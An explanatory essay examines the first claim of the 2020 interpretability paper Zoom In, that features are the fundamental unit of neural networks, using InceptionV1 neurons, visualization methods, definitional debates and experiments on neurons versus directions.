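# The claim in Zoom In (2020) that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks

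## What is Zoom In, and which network does it study?

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* is an essay on interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain in human terms what a trained neural network computes. Six researchers at the AI company OpenAI (Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter) published it on 10 March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. The first of its three claims is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is roughly a measurement that the network computes from its input, such as how strongly a patch of an image resembles a curve.

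Zoom In, which has six authors, says that most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of everything a network does. It proposes studying single neurons and even single weights instead, and spending thousands of hours tracing them if necessary. The title refers to the microscope, which let biologists study cells when before they could study only whole organisms and tissues. Olah began this line of work in 2018 and presented an earlier version of the essay in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI.

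The essay opened a series that *Distill* named the Circuits thread. A circuit here is a group of features and the weights that connect them. The journal invited short articles on single circuits or small families of neurons, along with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. The plan was to go through one network neuron by neuron and try to understand each neuron and its connections. Later articles describe the network's first five layers, examine the neurons that detect curves at length, and report an attempt to rebuild those curve detectors by hand. *Zoom In* is an overview, and much of the detailed evidence is in those later articles.

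### InceptionV1

*Zoom In* studies InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), after it won that year's ImageNet classification challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge used about 1.2 million of them for training, each with one correct label out of 1,000. Some of the labels are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Olah and his co-authors point out that the network has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, so it is not very surprising that many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs.

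The winning entry had a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning the correct label was missing from its top five predictions for about one image in fifteen. It achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network using one crop per image had a top-5 error of 10.07%. The Circuits thread studies a single network of this kind.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute a number from the numbers in the layer below. InceptionV1 begins with three plain layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine larger modules named mixed3a to mixed5b, often shortened to 3a to 5b. Each module runs several sets of filters of different sizes side by side and joins their outputs into one layer. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and most of the descriptions come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 *Distill* article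 that illustrates what the neurons from 3a to 5b respond to.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Image positions | What the neurons tend to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 to conv2d2 | 64, 64, 192 | 112 × 112, then 56 × 56 | edges, colour contrasts, short lines |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 256, 480 | 28 × 28 | textures and other local patterns, including curves |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 | 14 × 14 | dog eyes, wheels, snouts, turtle shells |
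| mixed5a, mixed5b | 832, 1,024 | 7 × 7 | balls and traffic lights in 5a; hard to say in 5b |

In the slide deck *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks), Olah (2020) put the total at about 10,000 neurons. The layers in the table add up to only 5,808. The sum rises to 9,584 if we also count the narrow intermediate layers inside the modules and the hidden layers of two side classifiers that the designers used only during training. Olah may have rounded this figure, but gives no breakdown. A determined group of people could hope to work through 10,000 neurons.

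Most of the evidence in *Zoom In* comes from GoogLeNet, a network with a reputation for being easy to interpret, which matters when judging the essay's claims about neural networks in general. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. Three of *Zoom In*'s six authors (Olah, Schubert and Carter) had worked on that article.

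### How a neuron gets its value

The number that a neuron produces is its activation. When the number is high, researchers say that the neuron fires. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The last step is a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, for inputs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and bias *b*:

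activation = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

As an invented example, suppose a neuron responds to dog faces. It receives the activations of two neurons in the layer below, one for eyes and one for snouts, from both the upper and lower halves of a small patch of the image.

| Input neuron | Place in the patch | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye | upper | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
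| eye | lower | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| snout | upper | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| snout | lower | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The products add up to 9. Adding the bias of −4 gives 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron fires at 5. If the face is upside down, the eye reading of 1.5 falls in the lower half and the snout reading of 2 in the upper half, and both are multiplied by a weight of −1. The sum is −3.5, the bias lowers it to −7.5, and ReLU makes it zero. A snout in the right place with no eyes above it gives 6 − 4 = 2, a weak response. So a positive weight means that the lower neuron excites the upper one when it fires in that place, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the upper one.

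The calculation covers one patch of the image. A convolutional network repeats it across the whole image with the same weights and bias, and this repetition is the convolution. The resulting grid of activations shows where in the image the pattern appears. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the channel. Each channel is a detector that the network applies at every position. In mixed4c the cube measures 14 × 14 × 512. Some authors call each cell of the cube a neuron, which would give mixed4c about 100,000 neurons. *Zoom In* uses "neuron" for a whole channel, so mixed4c has 512 neurons, each with 196 activations per image. In the usual shorthand, 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e.

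Real neurons have far more weights than the invented one. Some curve detectors in mixed3b cover a patch of 5 × 5 positions, and the layer below, mixed3a, has 256 neurons, so a full description of one such detector involves 6,400 weights. To make this manageable, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) looks at one lower neuron and one upper neuron at a time. The weights between the two form a small grid that shows the positions in which the lower neuron excites the upper one.

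The weights in those grids only approximate what the network computes. To save computation, InceptionV1 first reduces the 256 channels to a much smaller number (32 in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b), applies ReLU, and then runs the 5 × 5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the reduction and the filter together, ignoring the ReLU in between.

Training sets the network's weights by adjusting them little by little so that its final labels become more accurate, and it optimizes for nothing else. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) note in *Curve Detectors* that this procedure doesn't explicitly optimize for neurons that detect curves. If such a neuron forms, someone has to find it after training.

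### Feature visualization and dataset examples

Researchers can find out what a neuron responds to by building an image that activates it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation. They shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat this 2,560 times. If the neuron detects curves, curves appear in the image. Every mark in the finished image is there because it helped make the neuron fire, so *Zoom In* treats feature visualization as evidence of a causal link between a pattern and a neuron.

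Without constraints, however, the method mostly produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. To prevent this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert restrict the search. Between steps they shift the picture by a few pixels, rotate it by up to five degrees and rescale it slightly, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can build up. They also make the adjustments in a mathematical form that slows the growth of fine noise. The final image therefore reflects some of the researchers' choices as well as the neuron.

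A second limit is that the method usually yields one picture of one extreme case, which can mislead. The picture for neuron 4a:143 contained a pair of eyes under downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, optimized to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upwards. The main thing they shared was the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responds mainly to this texture. One showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

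Those photographs are dataset examples, the other method for studying a neuron. A researcher runs many real images through the network, records how strongly the neuron fires for each, and looks at the images that make it fire most strongly. This shows how the neuron responds to the kind of image the network has to classify. It can also reveal a second, unrelated kind of image that makes the neuron fire, which a single optimised picture can easily miss. Researchers can also look beyond the strongest responses. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images across the full range of responses for the curve detector 3b:379 and found that it fires in only 11% of cases. In the rest, the sum before ReLU is negative, so the activation is zero.

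Photographs alone can make it hard to tell what a neuron detects, because many things occur together in them. A large share of the images that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks. Someone who had only those images might well call it a clock detector, but the neuron is responding to the curved rim. Its activation is a single number for a whole patch, so we can't tell from that number which part of the patch produced it.

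Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, and researchers tend to use them together. Olah gives neuron 4b:409 as an example. The photographs that excite it show dog heads, but dog heads would also excite a detector for snouts, or for some texture of fur found only on heads. The optimised image has a snout, eyes and fur in a definite arrangement, which fits a dog-head detector much better than either alternative. For neuron 4a:143, the photographs helped to correct an impression from the first optimised image.

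It was unclear in 2020 how much evidence of this sort was enough. Olah remarks in the slides that machine learning has no tradition of evaluating such claims about neurons. Zoom In also addressed a disagreement over whether networks contain meaningful neurons at all. Many researchers took it almost for granted that they do, since standard accounts of deep learning had long described a hierarchy in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects. Others were deeply sceptical, and thought that networks relied mainly on texture and local structure, or on patterns that people can neither see nor name, and that a neuron which looked like an ear detector had probably been misread. Olah and colleagues found the dispute hard to pin down, because published papers expressed only part of it and people had no settled vocabulary for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector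 highly correlated with an object". After spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they themselves believed that the typical neuron is understandable, though not always easily.

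## What do the three claims say?

Claim 1 of Zoom In is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they "correspond to directions", and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest case is a single neuron. Claim 2 is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The circuits Olah and colleagues had in mind often contain fewer than a dozen features but can be much larger. Claim 3, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Zoom In calls all three claims "deliberately speculative" and notes that other researchers had already suggested ideas like claims 1 and 3.

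Zoom In modeled its three claims on three claims about cells, which biology textbooks credit to Theodor Schwann and date to 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things, that it exists both as a separate entity and as a building block of the organism, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was, as Olah and colleagues put it, "horribly wrong". They thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might fail in the same way. A weaker claim, such as that some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves, would have been much safer, but it would have given other researchers little reason to look for anything similar elsewhere.

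Features are harder to identify than the cells they are compared to. A cell's membrane is a boundary that can be seen under a good microscope, but nothing visible marks which of the infinitely many directions in a layer of 512 neurons are features. Researchers need a criterion for picking them out, and much of the later disagreement is about what that criterion should be.

Olah and colleagues also meant the claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. Either kind could hold without the other. Features might exist in every network but be so numerous that people learn little from cataloguing them, or they might be a convenient fiction that still helps people predict what a network will do.

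### What "fundamental unit" could mean

Olah and colleagues don't define "fundamental". They could mean that networks consist of features, that explanations work best at the level of features, or that features can't be split into anything smaller.

Conway's Game of Life shows how much the first two claims can differ. The game is a grid of squares that switch on and off by a fixed rule. It is easy to work out what a single square will do next, but predicting the whole grid a million steps ahead from its squares takes a huge amount of computation. People who study the game do much better by following recurring patterns, such as gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. Gliders are therefore often the better unit for explaining the game, even though it consists only of squares.

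Zoom In often describes what networks are made of. It says that they "consist of meaningful, understandable features", and it describes how a network assembles a car from wheels and windows. The claim has to be about the computation that a trained network carries out, because designers build the network itself out of neurons and weights. InceptionV1 had all its neurons before training, when none of them had yet learned to detect curves.

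To support that claim, researchers have to show that the network uses a feature, which is harder than showing that they can read it off the activations. In an example discussed in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier could identify a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, with over 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such classifiers relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, so it may hardly have used that information. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability researchers often claim to have found what is really inside a model when they have shown only that a description is useful.

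The evidence from very small networks is stronger. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could check directly how a network stored each one. They concluded that the description of these networks in terms of features was the "ground truth" and more than a useful interpretation after the fact. They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

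The idea that features are the best level for explanation fits the wording of claim 1 at least as well. Olah and colleagues say they often find it "most helpful" to talk about individual neurons, and that other combinations are sometimes "a more useful way to analyze networks". They hoped researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. The Game of Life is a reason for caution, because understanding every small part doesn't guarantee a workable account of the whole. A trained network is in one respect a more promising case than a random grid, because it has learned from photographs of a world full of recurring objects, and some of that structure may well reappear inside it.

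The essay offers little support for the idea that features are indivisible, though later authors have adopted it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety — A Review*, define features as fundamental units that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors", and compare them to cells, citing *Zoom In*. But cells have parts, and *Zoom In* mentions organelles and proteins. The essay's glossary also has an entry for polysemantic features, which can be split because they respond to several unrelated things.

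Bereska and Gavves build on a test that counts a feature as reducible if it separates into independent patterns that occur together, or if it is a mixture of patterns that never do. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to both. One head can't face both ways at once, so this neuron looks like a mixture of patterns that never occur together. The test might well count it as reducible, but Olah and colleagues treat it as a single, genuine feature.

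### What counts as a feature

In the glossary, Olah and colleagues define a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which means any rule that turns an image into a single number. The average brightness of a photograph qualifies. So does the activation of any neuron in a network with random weights. If a layer's neurons have activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for an image *x*, then any choice of numbers *v*₁ to *v*ₙ gives a direction and a scalar function:

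*f*(*x*) = *v*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *v*₂*a*₂(*x*) + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ(*x*)

The definition of a feature is so broad that even a combination of neurons with randomly chosen weights counts as one. Almost any network would therefore satisfy claim 1, which makes the claim nearly empty.

Two narrower terms in the glossary make the claim more specific. A meaningful feature "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear, though it may do so imperfectly. A pure feature responds to only one latent variable, an underlying property that varies from image to image. The glossary also restates claim 1 as the view that features in neural networks are typically meaningful and open to rigorous study, a view that could turn out to be false. The table applies each term to neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

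| Term | What it requires | What claim 1 would then mean | Does 4e:55 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a single number that depends on the input | networks compute numbers from their inputs | yes |
| Meaningful feature | a response to a property that people can put into words | most of what a network measures has a describable meaning | arguably |
| Pure feature | a response to only one underlying property | most of what a network measures is one thing at a time | no |

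The middle answer is uncertain because "a cat face, a car front or a cat leg" is a description in words. A defender of claim 1 could therefore call the neuron meaningful, and could do the same for any neuron by making the list longer. Requiring purity prevents this, but then someone has to decide what counts as one property. Zoom In treats the two orientations of a dog's head as versions of the same thing, and cats and cars as unrelated. Most people would agree, but that judgement comes from human categories and can't be settled by measuring the network.

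### Later attempts at a definition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Olah and their colleagues considered three definitions and found the broad one unsatisfactory. If any function of the input is a feature, they wrote, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", though it seems more like a mixture of two. They had also been impressed that the same features kept forming in different models, which the broad definition doesn't capture.

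Toy Models of Superposition (2022) considers defining features as properties that people can understand. This definition covers curves and floppy ears, but it excludes anything that a network discovers before people do. The paper's example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold relied on an important chemical structure that no chemist had recognised, that structure would not count as a feature until somebody understood it.

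Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. That is, networks larger than some size *N* reliably have a neuron for it. Curves qualify, since researchers find curve detectors in a range of vision models above some minimum size. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition is slightly circular, and that it is unhelpful for the more common case of a feature that has no neuron of its own in any network studied so far. Failing to find such a neuron in a network of size *n* shows only that *N*, if it exists, is at least as large as *n*, so a search can never show that a property isn't a feature. They thought that even very large networks might leave a large fraction of their features without dedicated neurons, although any particular feature should get one in a large enough network,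 provided that features differ in importance.

They weren't very attached to this definition either. They thought it was probably important not to settle on one too early, and cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often research leads people to rethink their definitions.

The word "feature" can refer to two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, the internal component that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. For a floppy-ear detector, the vehicle is the neuron and the content is floppy ears. In *Zoom In*, a feature is mostly a vehicle, since it is a neuron or a direction. In the 2022 definition, a feature is a property of the input, which makes it content. Claim 1 sounds odd under that later definition because floppy ears are not units of a neural network.

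Researchers have continued to use the word in different ways. Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive". They prefer to define features as independent components of a model whether or not these match human concepts, because more capable models may come to use concepts that people find alien. This drops the part of claim 1 that says features are understandable. Joshi and colleagues found four uses in the literature:

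- individual neurons
- directions in activation space
- entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions
- nodes in a circuit

They attribute the variety to "genuine disagreement" over the right level at which to analyse a network. Their own definition is purely geometric. A feature is a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin of the activation space, and whether it means anything has to be shown separately. This is almost as broad as the 2020 glossary's definition, but deliberately so, and it is clearly a definition rather than a finding about networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, but leaves its mathematical form open.

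Claim 1's phrase "fundamental unit" is still used, but more narrowly. Olah and colleagues applied it to neural networks as a whole, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), like Bereska and Gavves, calls the feature the "fundamental unit" of neural network representations.

### How the claims depend on one another

Claim 2 depends on claim 1 because the nodes of a circuit are features. A strong positive weight between a neuron that detects wheels and one that detects cars makes sense, because a wheel is evidence of a car. Nobody could interpret the weight this way without knowing what the two neurons detect.

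Circuits also provide evidence for features. Zoom In offers seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, and three of them come from circuits. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, noted in the Alignment Newsletter that the success of those three also supports claim 2. But an explanation of one neuron may rely on explanations of its neighbours, and if researchers have misread the neighbours, the agreement between these explanations is weaker evidence than it seems.

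Olah and colleagues write that the failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to research on circuits, unlike the failure of claims 1 and 2. Each network's features could still be understandable even if no other network shared them, but researchers would have to learn each network from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought researchers would then need to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. Shah called universality the most speculative of the claims and said it had no direct support.

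Claim 1 is about neural networks in general, so it still requires other networks to contain features that people can understand, though not necessarily the same features as InceptionV1. Under the 2022 definition, a property counts as a feature only when large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to it. Features then recur across large networks by definition, so claim 1 already includes a version of universality.

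### What would count against claim 1?

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability in 2020 to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, in which researchers do not agree on what to study or how to judge the results. They suggested borrowing the standards of natural science, so that a claim about a network would have to be falsifiable, meaning that observations could prove it wrong. They had in mind small claims, such as an explanation of a circuit. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights, and that if the prediction fails, the explanation was wrong.

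Claim 1 is much harder to refute in this way. It describes the typical case without quantifying it, so one neuron that makes no sense is only weak evidence against it. Zoom In itself presents neurons with several meanings, such as 4e:55, and still makes the claim. It also allows that when a neuron makes no sense, another direction in the layer may. Since there are infinitely many directions, searching without finding one that makes sense doesn't show that none exists.

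The claim is easier to test without some of its wording. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah left out fundamental units and directions and restated it as the claim that features, which he took to be the activation values of hidden layers, are understandable. To test this, researchers could pick neurons at random, or pick directions by some other rule fixed in advance, and describe what each one detects. They could then use those descriptions to predict activations on new images, including images that activate the neuron only weakly. If most of the predictions failed, that would be strong evidence against the claim that features are typically meaningful. Good predictions for a few hand-picked neurons would be little evidence about the typical case.

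A description of a feature can predict its activations well but misidentify what the network uses. Researchers can test this by changing the activation along the feature's direction and checking whether later layers respond as the description implies. If later layers usually didn't respond that way, features would look more like a way for people to summarize the network than like units of its computation.

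Claim 1 combines two properties that Elhage and colleagues separate, and a network could lack either one. A network's activations are decomposable if they break down into features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features, and linear if each feature corresponds to a direction. If a feature's meaning kept changing with the values of the others, nobody could study features one at a time, which would be a bigger problem for claim 1 than finding that some features are not directions. Elhage and colleagues considered decomposability the most important property. Whether activations are linear also depends on what one counts as a feature, so the difficulty of defining features affects this test too.

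Even a long list of well-tested features might leave out something important. If researchers could explain 95% of a network's weights, the other 5% might do very little, or might be essential to some behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They could check by rebuilding the network from the explained part alone and measuring how much worse it performs. A large drop would mean that the features found so far are not enough to account for what the network does, even if each one is real. Shah was impressed that one of the researchers had rebuilt the curve-detecting circuit, which has about 50,000 parameters, by hand, but he noted that this was still far from the billions of parameters in large language models.

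## Is a feature a neuron or a direction?

The wording of claim 1 allows for either. In the note that defines a direction, Olah and colleagues often prefer single neurons but leave room for other combinations, especially when a neuron is polysemantic, like 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. They similarly report that, in their experience, neurons, "or in some cases, other directions", are typically understandable.

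The claim in Zoom In is about directions, but nearly all the worked examples that support it are single neurons. These include the curve detectors, the high-low frequency detectors (which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other), the dog-head detector, and the car detector in mixed4c. The one exception is the car feature in the layer after mixed4c, where the network spreads it over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues don't give the coefficients of this combination or put it through the tests they applied to the curve detectors.

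### The geometry of directions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. We can plot each input as a point on a plane, called the layer's activation space, with the first neuron's activation along one axis and the second neuron's along the other. An arrow along the first axis represents the first neuron, and an arrow between the axes represents a mixture of the two. The arithmetic is the same for mixed4c, whose activation space has 512 axes.

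The weighted sum that gives a direction's activation is known as a dot product. If the input's activations are *a* = (3, 4) and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then

*v* · *a* = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

The arrow *v* has length 1, so the dot product measures how far the input lies along it. The input (3, 4) lies exactly along *v*, so the dot product is 5, its full distance from the origin. The input (5, 0) is just as far from the origin and activates the first neuron more, but it activates *v* at only 3. Unlike a neuron's activation after ReLU, a direction's activation can be negative, because some of its coefficients can be negative.

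Directions can also be the nodes of a circuit, and for this we need the weight between two of them. The glossary gives it as *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ, where *n*₁ is a direction in the lower layer, *n*₂ is a direction in the upper layer and *W* is the table of weights between their neurons. The small ᵀ turns a row of numbers into a column so that the multiplication works. Take *n*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), *n*₂ = (1, 0) and this table for *W*:

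| | to upper neuron 1 | to upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| from lower neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
| from lower neuron 2 | 0 | −1 |

We first multiply *n*₁ by *W*, which gives the effect of *n*₁ on each upper neuron, and then take the dot product with *n*₂:

*n*₁*W* = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0, 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1)) = (1.2, −0.8)

(1.2, −0.8) · (1, 0) = 1.2

Here *n*₂ is the first upper neuron, and the direction *n*₁ excites it with a weight of 1.2. If *n*₁ were also a single neuron, say (1, 0), the weight would be 2, the ordinary weight in the table. In a convolutional layer, the result is a small grid of weights, as it is for two neurons.

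The formula ignores ReLU, which matters little when *n*₂ is a single neuron, because the neuron adds up its inputs before applying ReLU. When *n*₂ is a mixture, ReLU acts on each upper neuron before we mix them. If *n*₂ is instead (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.08, or almost no connection. Suppose the lower neurons have activations of 0.6 and 0.8, which is one unit along *n*₁, and there are no biases. The upper neurons then receive 1.2 and −0.8, ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, and the activation along *n*₂ is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, nine times the formula's value. A weight into a mixture of neurons is therefore a rougher guide to what the network does than a weight into a single neuron.

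### Are neurons better than random directions?

If any direction were as meaningful as any other, there would be little reason to study neurons in particular. In 2013, Christian Szegedy, who later led the InceptionV1 paper, and his colleagues compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that scored highest along random directions. They found the two sets equally coherent and concluded that most of the meaning was in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

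In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by counting how many concepts matched a layer's axes before and after rotating them. Rotation would reduce the count if training had lined up concepts with individual neurons, but if Szegedy was right, it would only change which concepts matched.

To count the matches, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each neuron, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. For each concept, they then divided the area shared by the neuron's regions and the concept's regions by the total area that the two covered. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector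 for that concept. Finally, they counted the concepts that had at least one detector.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, which they had trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. The layer has 256 neurons. When they replaced these with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The more they rotated the axes from the neurons toward the random directions, the more the number fell.

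The rotated layer contained the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed that a network could learn to do this. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

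This is good evidence that neurons are special, at least in AlexNet. The threshold of 0.04 is low, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it didn't affect how networks ranked. The vocabulary is a more serious limitation, because a neuron or direction that detects something missing from Broden scores nothing. The experiment therefore measures how well the axes fit a list of English words, which may differ from how well they fit the network's own categories.

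The 2013 and 2017 results may differ partly because of the methods used. Zhou and colleagues show a random direction whose top images looked like a very consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset it matched heads less well than the best single neuron did. Looking only at the top few images can therefore easily lead someone to overrate a random direction.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took a middle position in *Feature Visualization*, also in 2017. In their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons, and they hand-picked the random directions they displayed. After looking at examples such as 4e:55, they also wrote that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". They could make useful new directions by adding neurons together, as when the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced pictures of black and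 white mosaics. But they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and weren't sure that particularly meaningful ones existed. Less than three years later, Olah and Schubert made claim 1 with their co-authors in *Zoom In*.

### Are chosen directions better than neurons?

Comparing neurons with the best directions available is a stronger test than comparing them with random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this in *Net2Vec*, two years before *Zoom In*. They used Broden again, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they found the neuron that best marked out the concept's region in an image. They then trained a weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer to do the same, and compared the two on images they had not used for training. In a second task, the neurons only had to indicate whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

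The combinations did better on average at both tasks, by up to four times for some colours. Performance at marking out regions using AlexNet's last convolutional layer peaked at about 8 neurons for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Performance at detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving at around 50 neurons for most categories, but at only about 15 for scenes.

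Fong and Vedaldi had expected something like this because a layer has a few hundred neurons and a network may need to distinguish many more concepts. At least some concepts would then have to share neurons. They concluded that a single neuron usually captures only part of a concept, and that many neurons help encode several concepts.

These results support the word "directions" in claim 1, but they don't show that the network uses the combinations. The evidence of use is better for the curve detectors, which researchers traced to later neurons that use them.

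### Why the axes might be special

It is odd at first sight that features should line up with neurons at all. In a network without ReLU, they would have no reason to. Suppose that such a network has two layers, with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, so that its output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. We can rotate the middle layer by any rotation *O* and have the next layer rotate it back:

*W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

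The output is identical, although every neuron in the middle layer now computes something different. Training adjusts the network based only on its output, so it doesn't favor one set of axes over another.

ReLU changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. Take a layer with two neurons whose sums before ReLU are (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes we apply ReLU along. We can still swap two neurons, or double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights, without affecting the output, but most rotations do affect it. Researchers call a layer's axes a *privileged basis* when the network treats them differently from other directions in this way.

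Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how rotating a trained network's layers affects its accuracy. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated its first layer at random just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell considerably despite the retraining, and the network did about as badly as one whose frozen layers had never been trained. Zhou and colleagues had found that rotation did almost no harm, but they rotated a layer's output after the nonlinearity, where the next layer could reverse it.

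A privileged basis may give features a reason to align with neurons, but it doesn't force them to. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the hypothesis that functions like ReLU encourage independent features to align with individual neurons, but adds that in many cases they don't align perfectly.

Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, then matched the neurons of each pair as closely as they could. The correlation between matched neurons stayed well below 1, even in networks 32 times wider than the standard version. A network needs a suitable set of axes, but many sets seem to be suitable. So the fact that something is a neuron in one network is weak evidence that it is a natural unit of the task.

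How closely features line up with neurons may depend on details of the network's design. Zhou and colleagues found noticeably fewer interpretable neurons in a network trained with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training. They suspected that batch normalization made it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learned. Black and colleagues mention that the original InceptionV1 had no batch normalization, though a widely used later version does. Its absence could be part of the reason the original's neurons are so easy to interpret, but neither group tested this.

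Some networks have layers with no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a modern language model reads from and adds to. No function like ReLU acts directly on its individual entries, so there is little reason to expect each entry to mean something. Claim 1 would barely apply to the residual stream if it were only about neurons. Including directions lets it apply there, which is a good reason for the hedge.

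### Does the hedge protect the claim?

The hedge makes the claim harder to refute, because when a neuron makes no sense, the feature may just be in some other direction. Olah and colleagues give no rule for choosing among the infinitely many directions in a layer.

With so many directions to choose from, someone who picks one after seeing the images can also find false support for almost any interpretation. A direction in mixed4c has 512 coefficients. If 512 images, each with one list of activations, are divided into two groups at random, and no list is a linear combination of the others, then there is a direction along which the activation is exactly 1 for every image in the first group and 0 for every image in the second.

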